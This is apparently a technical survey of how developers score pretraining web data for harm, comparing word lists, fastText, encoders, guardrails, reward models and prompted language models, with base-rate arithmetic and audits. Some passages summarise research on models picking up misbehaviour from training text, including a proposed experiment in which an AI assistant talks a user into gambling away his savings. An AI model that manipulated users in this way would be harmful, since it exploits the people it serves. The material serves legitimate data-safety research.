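The vomiting instructions come from a website about soundproofing, and their author may have been writing for readers with food poisoning. The page is labeled Toxic because a reader with an eating disorder could misuse the instructions. Mendu and colleagues describe their scheme as based on intent, but the Toxic label covers both approval of a harm and usable instructions for it.

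To get reference labels, they took a million random pages from Common Crawl and used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might touch on one of the harms. From these they sampled pages on every topic in the scheme, then added some unrelated pages, for an evaluation set of 491. Two in-house experts, each with over five years' experience of assessing such content, labelled the pages independently and discussed their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, but it is unclear whether this was calculated from the labels before or after the discussions. Agreement was lower among the annotators of *ValuesML*, but labelling text for 19 values is harder than choosing among three labels.

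Harmful pages that the broad prompt missed were unlikely to be included in the set. The prompt caught all of the roughly 200 pages Mendu and colleagues tested it on, but they had found those pages with search engines, which tend to return obvious cases. The set also has few examples of some harms. Only 12 pages were Toxic for self-inflicted harm, and the reported precision of 0.59 and recall of 0.83 would fit a prompt that found 10 of them and raised 7 false alarms.

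The prompt had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 on hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute these scores to what they call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without justifying it, as the newspaper story about the councillor does. Reporting pages also account for most of HarmFormer's false positives.

HarmFormer's test labels, like those of Maini and colleagues, came from the same annotator that labelled the training data, so its overall F1 of 0.85 measures how well it imitates the prompt. If the prompt wrongly labels the newspaper story Toxic and HarmFormer correctly labels it Topical, the test counts an error. For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer agrees closely with the prompt (0.88), but the prompt did not agree well with the experts (0.69), so HarmFormer has probably learned many of the prompt's mistakes.

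They also tested HarmFormer on texts it had no part in labelling, a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the prompt and 0.66 for Perspective API. The set consists of sentences labelled only as toxic or non-toxic, so it can't show whether HarmFormer distinguishes reports of hate from hate itself on full web pages. HarmFormer also reads at most 1,024 tokens, which is a problem for long texts like the novel.

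### Why a small error rate matters

Web corpora contain a lot of Topical text, especially filtered ones. Mendu and colleagues ran the prompt on a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages Toxic and 3.4% Topical, compared with 2.1% and 6.8% for C4 and 3.9% and 10.6% for FineWeb. The filtered corpora contain fewer shopping pages and more pages on news, health and law, where people discuss harms. A scorer that confuses discussion with endorsement would therefore mislabel more of a corpus that a developer has already filtered for quality.

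The imbalance is greatest for hate and violence. In FineWeb, the prompt labelled 0.3% of pages Toxic and 3.5% Topical for this category, or about twelve Topical pages for every Toxic one. Suppose these shares are right, and a scorer finds 61% of the Toxic pages and mistakes only 5% of the Topical ones for Toxic. It would flag 0.18% of the corpus correctly and another 0.18% wrongly, so about half of what it removed as hate would be news, history and criticism of hate.

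### Newer annotators

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and nobody seems to have published results from repeating either test with recent ones. The closest evidence comes from content moderation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, chosen to represent a full day on Twitter. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision.

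That result could reflect the rarity of hateful tweets rather than GPT-5.1 confusing mention with use. On average across languages, only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and at that prevalence even a scorer that makes few mistakes has low precision. Tonneau and colleagues examined the mistakes of the smaller supervised classifiers in detail and found that tweets quoting or mentioning hate caused some of them. The most common mistake was flagging tweets that were rude but not hateful.

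*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen chatbot conversations for harm, on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These rates don't apply to flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. One of the wrongly flagged sentences describes scraping the rough skin off a wart to reveal tiny blood clots. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged it, and Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial, under the category "unethical acts".

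The guardrails were given each sentence alone, as if a user had typed it, and a full page would have provided more context. Small classifiers and guardrails of about 8 billion parameters still have this weakness. The best current models may well be free of it, especially with a prompt like that of Gligorić and colleagues, but a developer who plans to rely on one should first test it on pages that report on harm.

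### Author's stance or effect on the model

Even a perfect stance scorer might be the wrong tool for filtering pretraining data. Moderators need to consider stance so that they don't punish someone for repeating a slur in order to object to it. But a developer filtering a pretraining corpus cares about what the model learns, and a model that learns to predict a condemnation also learns to predict whatever the condemnation quotes.

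Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023). They trained a model on text about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German, and the model then answered in German when addressed as Pangolin. The depictions of AI that Tice and colleagues added to their training data worked in a similar way. But neither experiment shows what happens when the text disapproves of the behaviour.

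Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure code and a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, 16.7% of the model's answers to programming tasks contained security holes. This rose to 83.3% after training on insecure code presented as correct, and to 76.7% after training on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Training on prose that described the holes without showing any code led to 33.3%. All four percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition, so the test could have missed a protective effect of 20 percentage points from the warnings. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning, because it had learned the warning and the bad code as a single pattern.

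Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found something similar with facts and a much larger model. They wrote documents supporting six false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and added warnings before and after the text that the story was made up. Before fine-tuning, the model Qwen3.5-397B answered as if the claims were true 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after fine-tuning on the annotated documents, compared with 92.4% after training on the same documents without the warnings. Yet the figure was only 15.3% when the annotated documents were given in a prompt, so the model could interpret the warnings. On a smaller model, labelling the claims as fiction worked no better.

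Putting the denial inside the sentence did work. When the training documents used wording such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. Mayne and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each preceded by a statement that the model should not respond this way. One model became about as misaligned as it did without the statement, though others did not.

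These results suggest that the position of the condemnation within a document matters. An article that argues against a conspiracy theory sentence by sentence is probably harmless to train on. An extremist manifesto reprinted in full under an editor's warning may teach a model much the same thing as the bare manifesto, but a stance rubric could label both the article and the reprint Topical. The results are also a reason to test any method that leaves harmful text in place and adds a comment, as Minder and colleagues did.

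These findings may well not carry over to pretraining, because the experiments show a model many documents about a single claim or behaviour in a short time, whereas in pretraining such documents are scattered among everything else. A reader of the online summary of *Negation Neglect* pointed out that if models ignored such labels in pretraining, they should struggle to tell fiction from fact and might think that Harry Potter was real. A co-author replied that plenty of other text makes it clear that Harry Potter is fiction. The co-author also recalled an experiment, not in the paper, in which half of the documents supported a false claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the most outlandish claims ended up near zero.

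That last result supports keeping counterspeech. No scorer catches every Toxic page, and most of the pages that plainly contradict the missed ones are Topical. If a developer removes both Toxic and Topical pages, the missed Toxic pages stay in the corpus with few pages to contradict them.

Some exposure to harmful text may even help. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but their toxicity was easier to reduce in later training, as long as the amount of toxic text was not too large. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile this with the successes of filtering. Models pretrained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to teach it afterwards, while filtering for toxicity has not given such durable results. The paper hypothesizes that filtering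 works for knowledge, which a model can't use if it never learned it, but not for propensities such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which take no precise knowledge.

If this is right, the better criterion depends on the attribute. A scorer for dangerous knowledge should look for usable detail and ignore stance, because a biosecurity paper that describes a procedure to warn against it teaches the procedure as well as a manual would. For attitudes and behaviour, stance is probably the better guide for now, because people can usually check a stance label by reading the text, which they can't do for a label of the text's effect on a model.

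People disagree about what effects a text will have. Stranisci and colleagues asked their two students whether they would remove each sentence, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The students' agreement on the first question was only 0.46 (Cohen's kappa). Their reasons for removing some advertisements for sex work included the objectification of sex workers, and their reasons for keeping others included the visibility of sex workers. They also kept some sentences whose author plainly held a hostile view, such as a claim that the Democrats were letting in foreigners to win votes. A filter based on stance might well have removed that sentence, but the students kept it because a model would otherwise not learn about that political opinion.

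### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could compare the effects of stance and content directly by training five models whose data differ only in one small set of documents. The documents could concern an AI assistant that talks a user into gambling away his savings. Two models would get the same transcripts of such conversations, one with approving commentary and the other with condemning commentary. Two more would get prose that describes the behaviour without showing it, again with approval for one and condemnation for the other. The fifth would get none of these documents. If stance determines what a model learns, the models trained on condemnation should behave no worse than the fifth, and perhaps better. If content determines it, both transcript models should behave worse than the fifth. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) already uses part of this design,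 since its instructions for generating training data strictly separate documents that describe a misbehaviour from documents that demonstrate it.

A simpler test would use existing web pages. A developer could train one model on all the pages, one without the Toxic pages, and one without the Toxic and Topical pages, replacing whatever was removed with Safe text so that all three train on the same amount of text. Mendu and colleagues listed training on corpora filtered by their labels as future work. This test would be closer to practice, but it couldn't separate the effect of stance from that of subject matter, because Topical pages differ from Toxic ones in much more than stance.

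Either experiment would have to measure the models again after post-training, which turns them into assistants. Tice and colleagues trained one model on extra stories of misbehaving AI, and after the same post-training it was less misaligned than their ordinary model. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which documents link two behaviours and later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. The harm a document does would then depend partly on later training, and two developers could be right to score the same page differently.

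## Choosing a scorer: word lists, small classifiers, reward models and language models

A scorer has to apply a rubric to hundreds of millions of documents. It can be anything from a list of words to a language model with billions of parameters, and different scorers can disagree completely about the same page. For example, a hypothetical 1,500-word forum thread about keeping animals out of a vegetable garden is almost entirely about fences and netting, but its last reply politely explains, in 100 words, how to poison the neighbour's dog without getting caught. Instructions for an illegal act score 5 on Maini and colleagues' 0 to 5 scale, so the whole page should get a 5.

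### Word lists and fastText

A word-list scorer checks each word on a page against the list and flags the page if it finds a match, or more than a set number of matches. This takes almost no compute, covers the whole page however long, and makes the reason for each flag clear. It would probably find nothing in the forum thread. A developer could add "poison" to the list, but the scorer would then also flag pages about mushrooms and medicine cabinets.

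fastText, a text classifier that Facebook researchers published in 2016, learns its word weights from labelled examples. It stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every word. To score a page, it averages the vectors of all the words and passes the average through a linear layer:

$$p = \sigma\left(b + w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Multiplying the average vector by $w$ gives the same result as multiplying each vector by $w$ and then averaging. So fastText is in effect a word list with learned, graded weights. Each word has a fixed score, $w \cdot v_i$, and the page gets the mean of its words' scores.

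The formula doesn't account for word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. Developers can have fastText treat pairs of neighbouring words as extra words. This separates "never deceives" from "deceives", but it doesn't help when the denial comes in the next sentence.

Averaging also hides short passages in long pages. Suppose the words in the poisoning reply have a mean score of 6, the words in the rest of the thread have a mean score of −2, and $b$ is 0. The reply on its own gets $\sigma(6)$, or 0.998. The mean over all 1,500 words in the thread is about −1.5, so the full page gets 0.19.

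fastText is still popular because it is fast enough to run on an entire corpus without special hardware. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) gives the example of DCLM, an open project on choosing training data, whose fastText scorer learned what good text looks like from fine-tuning data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the researchers wanted to rank documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, but couldn't afford to compare every document with every question. They trained fastText to predict which documents would land in the top 10%, and ran that on the whole pool.

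In *RePro* (2025), researchers trained a language model to rephrase web pages, using DCLM's fastText score as the reward. The model drifted into an academic tone, which raised the score. They concluded that a metric can be useful for selecting data and still be a bad target for optimisation. This is less of a worry for a corpus of ordinary web pages, since few people write them to score well on a quality classifier.

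### Encoders with a classification head

An encoder is a neural network that turns each token in a passage into a vector. The vector depends on the tokens before and after it, so "shoot" gets one vector in an article on wedding photography and another in a threat. A classification head, usually a single linear layer, turns a summary of these vectors into a probability for each level of the rubric, and the page gets the most probable level.

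Building a small classifier takes the least compute when the encoder is left unchanged and only the head is trained. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Hindi corpus of 83 million documents. The language model Qwen2.5-32B provided the training labels by rating 320,000 of the documents for toxicity and educational value, each on five levels. An encoder pretrained on Hindi did better than one that covers many Indian languages. The toxicity classifier put 498,892 documents, or 0.6%, in the top two toxicity levels.

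Developers with more compute update the encoder as well. Mendu and colleagues did this for HarmFormer, which has a single encoder and five heads, one for each type of harm. Each head classifies a page as Safe, Topical or Toxic. They tried three encoders, which had F1 scores of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 for Toxic pages when given the same length of text. The training labels mattered much more than the choice of encoder. Hate-BERT, the weakest of the three, already specialised in hate speech, but its F1 was only 0.39 before they trained it on their own labels.

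### Documents that are too long to read at once

Encoders have a maximum input length, often 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The simplest solution is to truncate the page, scoring the beginning and ignoring the rest. Truncating the forum thread to 512 tokens would keep only about the first quarter and leave out the reply about the dog.

The alternative is to cut the page into chunks, score each one, and keep the highest score. Maini and colleagues did this with their encoders, and Mendu and colleagues did it with Perspective API, using chunks of 500 characters. The scorer would then read the poisoning reply, but reading the whole page takes more compute and creates more chances for error. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 18% of harmless articles that are 20 chunks long. A classifier with the same error rate per chunk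 that could read four times as much at once would need only 5 chunks and would wrongly flag 5% of those articles.

A longer input length also keeps more context around each passage, though the gain may be small on typical web pages. When Mendu and colleagues doubled HarmFormer's input length from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85.

### Guardrails

A guardrail such as Meta's Llama Guard is a fine-tuned language model. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories followed by a conversation, which it labels safe or unsafe. The version that Maini and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, so it takes about as much compute to run as a general language model of that size, but it doesn't rate how harmful the text is. To score a web page, the developer has to present it as a user's message or an assistant's reply, and either way it doesn't look much like the chats the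 guardrail was built for.

Llama Guard did reasonably well on the short sentences that Mendu and colleagues took from OpenAI, catching 81% of the toxic ones with a precision of 0.56. Adding category descriptions and two examples of each category to the prompt raised its F1 from 0.66 to 0.70. It did badly on the web pages of Maini and colleagues, flagging 10% of those with a reference score of 1 or more and 26% of those with a score of 3 or more.

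The 10% is not really a failure, because level 1 includes a restaurant review that praises the wine, and a guardrail that flagged it would be useless in a chatbot. The 26% is harder to excuse, although level 3 includes brief mentions of crime, which Llama Guard has no reason to flag. Some of the gap must come from the unfamiliar format and some from a different definition of harm, but the test can't separate the two. A guardrail is also built around someone else's rubric, so it wouldn't help a developer who wants to score pages for a different attribute, such as how they portray AI.

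### How reward models work

A reward model scores an output together with the input that prompted it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Developers use reward models mostly in post-training, to steer a chatbot towards answers that people like. They usually make one by taking a chat model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a new linear layer that outputs one number. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) follows this method. The reward model reads the entire conversation in the original chat model's format.

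Its training data consist of prompts, each with two candidate replies and a label for the better one. The loss, known as the Bradley-Terry objective and given in this form in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred reply, $y^{-}$ the other reply, and $r$ the model's score. If the preferred reply gets a 2 and the other a 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, it is 1.31, and training pushes them apart in the right direction. The labels are noisy, and many come from other language models rather than from people.

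Reward models can be small, but the small ones make many mistakes even when judging chat replies. The models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On a harmlessness benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the right chat reply, the smallest scored 69%, the 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 scored 76%, and the best version scored 87%.

### Why a reward model may misjudge a web page

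The loss depends only on the difference between two replies to the same prompt. Suppose we add an arbitrary amount $c(x)$, which depends on the prompt alone, to every score. Then

$$\big(r(x, y^{+}) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y^{-}) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}),$$

and the loss stays the same. A model could give every reply about gardening 10 extra points and its training would never correct this. In practice the bonus won't be completely arbitrary, since the same network scores all prompts, but nothing in the training data holds it in place. A developer who filters a corpus needs exactly the comparison that the loss leaves open. The developer has to put a recipe, a court report and a forum thread on one scale and cut it at one point.

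Giving every document the same prompt, such as "Write a web page", makes $c(x)$ a constant, but the reward model then has to score thousands of unrelated texts as replies to a request that hardly anyone makes. A bus timetable, for example, is a good web page even though it would be a terrible answer to most questions. The forum thread reads as a helpful set of answers about fences until the last hundred words, which a model trained to reward helpfulness might not penalize.

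A developer also can't tell from a low reward what is wrong with a text. People who compare chat replies usually consider helpfulness, accuracy, tone and safety together, so a dull page and a dangerous page may get the same score. Rewards have no natural zero, so although a toxicity classifier's 0.5 has at least a rough meaning on its own, a developer can interpret a reward of 0.5 only by comparing it with the rewards other texts get.

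These are reasons for doubt rather than results. The closest test is in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that grades other models' answers. Its developers compared random subsets of their training datasets with subsets of the same size picked by a reward model. The reward model helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others, so they used it only on some. Those datasets were for fine-tuning a grader, and web pages would probably be harder. A developer considering a reward model could test it with little effort on a few hundred pages that have reference labels for harm.

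### What earlier work meant by a reward

Papers on safer pretraining often cite Korbak and colleagues as the first to bring human preferences into pretraining. Their abstract describes "human preference scores given by a reward model". None of their three rewards, however, came from a model trained on comparisons:

| What they wanted to avoid | Where the reward came from | How it was computed |
|---|---|---|
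| Toxic text | Detoxify, an encoder with 124 million parameters trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments | Minus the probability that the sentence is toxic |
| Personal information | Scrubadub, which combines patterns for things like phone numbers with a model that finds names and places | Minus the number of detections per character |
| Badly formatted Python code | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against a style guide | Minus the number of violations per character |

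The first is the kind of classifier described above, the second is mostly rules, and the third is entirely rules. All three have a natural best score, which goes to a text with nothing wrong in it, and none involves a prompt. The experiments therefore never ran into the problems with chat reward models, and their success is not evidence that such models can score a corpus.

Korbak and colleagues compared normal pretraining with five ways of using scores, training small models on 3.3 billion tokens. The five were filtering, marking text as good or bad, two kinds of weighting, and a loss that lowers the probability of text scoring below a threshold. They judged the results by how much bad text a model produced and by how far its predictions had moved from GPT-3's, a rough measure of lost ability. Markers gave the best trade-off for toxicity and Python, and one of the best for personal information.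 Python was the only task where filtering led to a lower rate of bad text than markers did. Markers worked much better when applied to single sentences or lines than to whole documents, which is a good reason to store scores at that level. Training on marked text from the start also reduced toxicity more than normal pretraining followed by fine-tuning on marked text.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) also call their scorer a reward model, but it is a general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a rubric in its prompt. It rates each document for style, expertise, educational value, facts and efficiency, and writes a critique of one or two sentences. None of the five ratings concerns harm. Before training on a document, the researchers put a label from "low" to "high", or the critique, in front of it. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with labels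 on only the mathematics and code, averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without labels.

Their method for small fine-tuning datasets is closer to a real reward model, and it avoids the problem with $c(x)$. Ratings on these datasets bunched together, so they showed the language model two documents at a time and asked which would be more useful for training. They compared each document seven times and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the outcomes, which gave each document one score. Because documents on different subjects are compared directly, their scores are on a common scale. This method could also work for harm, but the language model has to read every document seven times, which takes too much compute for most corpora. A developer could instead compare only a sample of documents and train a small classifier on the resulting scores.

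### Prompted language models

A prompted annotator gets the rubric and the document in one prompt and generates a score, usually with a short reason, and a program then reads the output. It can follow definitions that would be hard to teach a small classifier with a few thousand examples, and a developer can change the rubric by editing the text. It also handles long documents. The *propella-1* models of Idahl and colleagues read up to about 64,000 tokens, so the whole garden thread would easily fit. A good annotator should give the thread a 5 and name the poisoning as the reason.

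Language models need more compute than small classifiers. Cui and colleagues use the standard estimate of two operations per parameter for each token read. By that estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 50 times as much compute per token as an encoder with 137 million. The rubric also adds tokens to read. Idahl and colleagues' full instructions take about 14,000, far more than a typical web page, although serving software can often process a repeated prompt once and reuse the result.

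They got round this by fine-tuning small language models on labels that large ones had produced with the full instructions. The small models then needed a prompt of only 800 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model had an overall agreement of 0.78 with Gemini 3 Pro, higher than any general model they compared it with, including Gemini 3 Flash with the full instructions. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 0.73. These figures cover 17 properties, only one of which is safety.

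Unreadable output and refusals are two practical failures that are easy to overlook. The LLaMA models that Maini and colleagues tried broke the required format about a quarter of the time, until the team supplied the start of each answer. Idahl and colleagues restricted generation so that only valid answers were possible, which is now the better solution. When Idahl and colleagues sent documents to commercial models for labelling, content filters sometimes blocked the problematic ones, and the team had to label some documents by hand. A developer who drops the refused documents loses many of the worst examples, which are the most useful for training a harm classifier.

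### A prompt belongs to its model

Mendu and colleagues refined their prompt for GPT-4o over several rounds, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, then gave the same prompt to three other models. The table shows how well each model found the pages their experts had labelled Toxic.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
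| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| A 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Perspective API had an F1 of 0.63 on the same pages. With Gemini 2 Flash, the elaborate prompt was no better than this old comment classifier, and with Gemma 2 it was much worse.

Most of the loss is in recall. The R1 distillation found about one Toxic page in thirty, which seems too low for a model that can reason at all. It may have put its answers in a format that the program didn't recognise, as the LLaMA models did. The four models also differ in ability as well as in their fit to the prompt, so separating the two effects would require tuning a prompt for each model and comparing the results. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a published prompt with a different model could see a similar loss.

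The direction of the errors isn't predictable. With the safety prompt of Maini and colleagues, LLaMA models flagged far too many pages, often giving a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human annotators had given a 0. One such page described a student's project to build robotic sunglasses and opened with a joke about the Earth ending in "a merciful ball of fire". LLaMA 3.1-8B gave it a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller LLaMA model gave a 3 to a page on rainfall forecasts for a Canadian valley, citing financial advice as the reason.

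All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to wording. But commercial providers retire models, so a developer who scores a corpus in stages may have to switch models halfway through. It is worth keeping a few hundred labelled pages and rescoring them whenever the prompt, the model or its version changes.

### The Safety Pretraining pipeline

Maini and colleagues combined an encoder with a prompted language model. They first had GPT-4o-mini score FineWeb pages with the safety prompt. Harmful pages are rare in FineWeb, which is already partly filtered, so they added toxic text from other sources. The encoders' training mix had 30,000 random FineWeb pages, 3,000 posts from the 4chan message board (125 from each of 24 categories), 3,000 examples from ToxiGen (a dataset of machine-generated hate speech), and 3,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw. These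 total 39,000, but the abstract mentions only 10,000 labelled examples.

Adding toxic text is sensible, but most of the safe examples are web pages, and many of the toxic ones are short posts and comments. A classifier could label many examples correctly just by learning to tell posts from pages. If it did, it would overestimate the toxicity of harmless forum threads and underestimate that of hateful essays.

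They compared five encoders, each with a linear head that picks one of the six levels. For the larger encoders, they trained the head alone for one pass through the data before updating the whole network, because a new head starts with random weights and can damage what the encoder has already learned. The same appendix calls the encoder frozen, which is inconsistent with updating the whole network. Picking a level worked better than predicting a number and rounding it.

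To catch more unsafe pages, they multiplied the loss on every example with a score above 0 by a factor $\lambda$, which was 100 for the larger encoders. The effect is easiest to see with just two outcomes, safe and unsafe. If a page has a true probability $q$ of being unsafe, the prediction $p$ with the lowest expected loss is

$$p = \frac{\lambda q}{\lambda q + 1 - q}.$$

With $\lambda = 100$ and $q = 0.01$, this comes to 0.50, so a page with a 1% chance of being unsafe is at the decision boundary, and anything riskier counts as unsafe. The arithmetic is more complicated with six levels, but the tendency is the same. This also means that this classifier's outputs should not be read as probabilities.

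Qwen 2.5-7B was chosen from five candidate language models after a test on 128 FineWeb pages. That sample was large enough to show that the LLaMA models flagged everything, but it contained too few harmful pages to show which model misses the fewest. Each document's final score was the higher of its scores from Qwen and gte-base, one of the encoders.

The table below shows results on held-out pages. F1 is averaged over the six levels, so a scorer must get the exact level right. The figures therefore look low next to those of Mendu and colleagues, who tested a single yes-or-no question. The recall columns count only whether a page falls on the correct side of the threshold.

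| Scorer | Parameters | F1 | Recall, level 1 and above | Recall, level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | | | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| gte-base | 137 million | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| gte-large | 434 million | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Ensemble of Qwen and gte-base | | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

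GPT-4o-mini produced both the reference labels and the encoders' training labels, which gives the encoders an advantage over Llama Guard and the profanity checker. This advantage probably explains much of why an encoder with 434 million parameters beats language models almost twenty times its size.

gte-large has the highest F1, at a fraction of the cost of running Qwen on a whole corpus. Maini and colleagues chose the ensemble anyway because they wanted a training set made up only of documents with a score of 0. For that purpose the cost of a missed page is that unsafe text gets in, while a false alarm costs only a harmless page, and there are plenty of those. gte-large lets through 11% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini put at level 1 or above, and the ensemble lets through 5%. Because they rewrote many of the flagged documents instead of deleting them, a false alarm didn't even always mean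 losing the content.

The ensemble takes the higher of its two members' scores, so its recall cannot be lower than either member's. If Qwen and gte-base made their mistakes independently, the ensemble would miss about 2% of the unsafe pages at level 1. It misses 5%, so the two scorers tend to miss the same pages. Two scorers trained on different labels might have fewer misses in common.

Recall alone isn't enough to choose a scorer, and the table doesn't give precision. A scorer that gave every page a 5 would have perfect recall in both columns. LLaMA 3.1-8B has the highest recall at level 3 (0.78), but it is the model that mistook a joke about the sun for a suggestion of self-harm. The ensemble also over-scores, often giving harmless pages scores above 0.

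The best choice therefore depends on the threshold. The classifier that Maini and colleagues released, which others have reused and audited, is based on gte-large, not on the ensemble. It does well at level 1 but misses a third of the pages at level 3 or above. Minder and colleagues used a classifier from this project, with a threshold of 3, to find every harmful document in their corpus. If it was the released one and performs on their corpus as it did on FineWeb, they would have found about two thirds of them.

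## Checking accuracy and agreement before the full run

Suppose a developer tests a scorer on 1,000 documents, half of them harmful. It flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, so 400 of its 425 flags are correct, a precision of 94%. The developer then runs it on 1,000,000 web documents, of which 2% are harmful. With the same error rates, the scorer flags 16,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents and 49,000 of the 980,000 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25%.

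In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless documents that the scorer wrongly flags. To reach a precision of 80% at a prevalence of 2%, this scorer would need to bring $f$ down from 5% to 0.4%. The developer's test could hardly show whether it had, since 0.4% of 500 harmless documents is two documents.

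### Test sets and corpora

Developers fill test sets with harmful text because labelling a random sample is expensive. If 2% of documents are harmful, finding 500 harmful ones means reading about 25,000 random documents. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, and that dataset builders usually give up a representative sample to save money. Their data then differs from what a classifier has to label in practice.

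Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured how much hate speech classifiers' performance depends on the test data. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day, had three annotators label each one, and ran public classifiers on them. The classifiers' average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of test cases for known weaknesses), 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

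Some of this drop occurs because hateful tweets were rare in the random sample, at only 0.7%. A classifier that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to that prevalence, so 9.4% is still about 13 times better than guessing. Tweets that were rude but not hateful also lowered the figure. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored highest.

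An enriched test set can also make a scorer look worse than it is. The 491 pages on which Mendu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o prompt have 167 Toxic labels and 211 Topical ones, so many of the harmless pages discuss a harm and are easy to mislabel. If each Toxic label belongs to a different page, the reported precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.79 imply about 20 false alarms among the other 324 pages, a false-positive rate of 6%. But the same prompt labelled only 2.1% of a million C4 pages Toxic in total, so its false-positive rate there can't be much above 2%. A developer therefore has to estimate the error rates for the formula from a random sample of the corpus, not from an enriched test set.

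With trustworthy error rates, the same arithmetic works in reverse and gives the prevalence. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that checks language models for authoritarian leanings, uses it to correct for mistakes by the classifier that labels the models' answers. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of documents that the scorer flags, then

$$\pi = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{r - f}.$$

In the example above, the scorer flags 6.5% of the corpus, and $(0.065 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05)$ recovers the true rate of 2%. When harm is rare, however, small errors in $f$ change the estimate a lot. If the developer had measured $f$ as 4% instead of 5%, the formula would have given 3.3%, and at 6% it would have given 0.7%. *AuAu* therefore also includes the error in $r$ and $f$ in its uncertainty estimates, since both are measured on a limited set of labelled examples.

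### An audit of a released classifier

Minder and colleagues ran the Safety Pretraining project's gte-large classifier on part of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus behind Olmo 3. To audit the classifier, they had Claude Opus 4.6 re-annotate 975 of the documents it had scored 5 and 1,000 of those it had scored 3 or 4.

| Classifier's score | Share of documents | Result of re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
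| 0 | 77.4% | Not sampled |
| 1 | 9.7% | Not sampled |
| 2 | 8.2% | Not sampled |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% got a 5 again, and 61% got a 0 or 1 |

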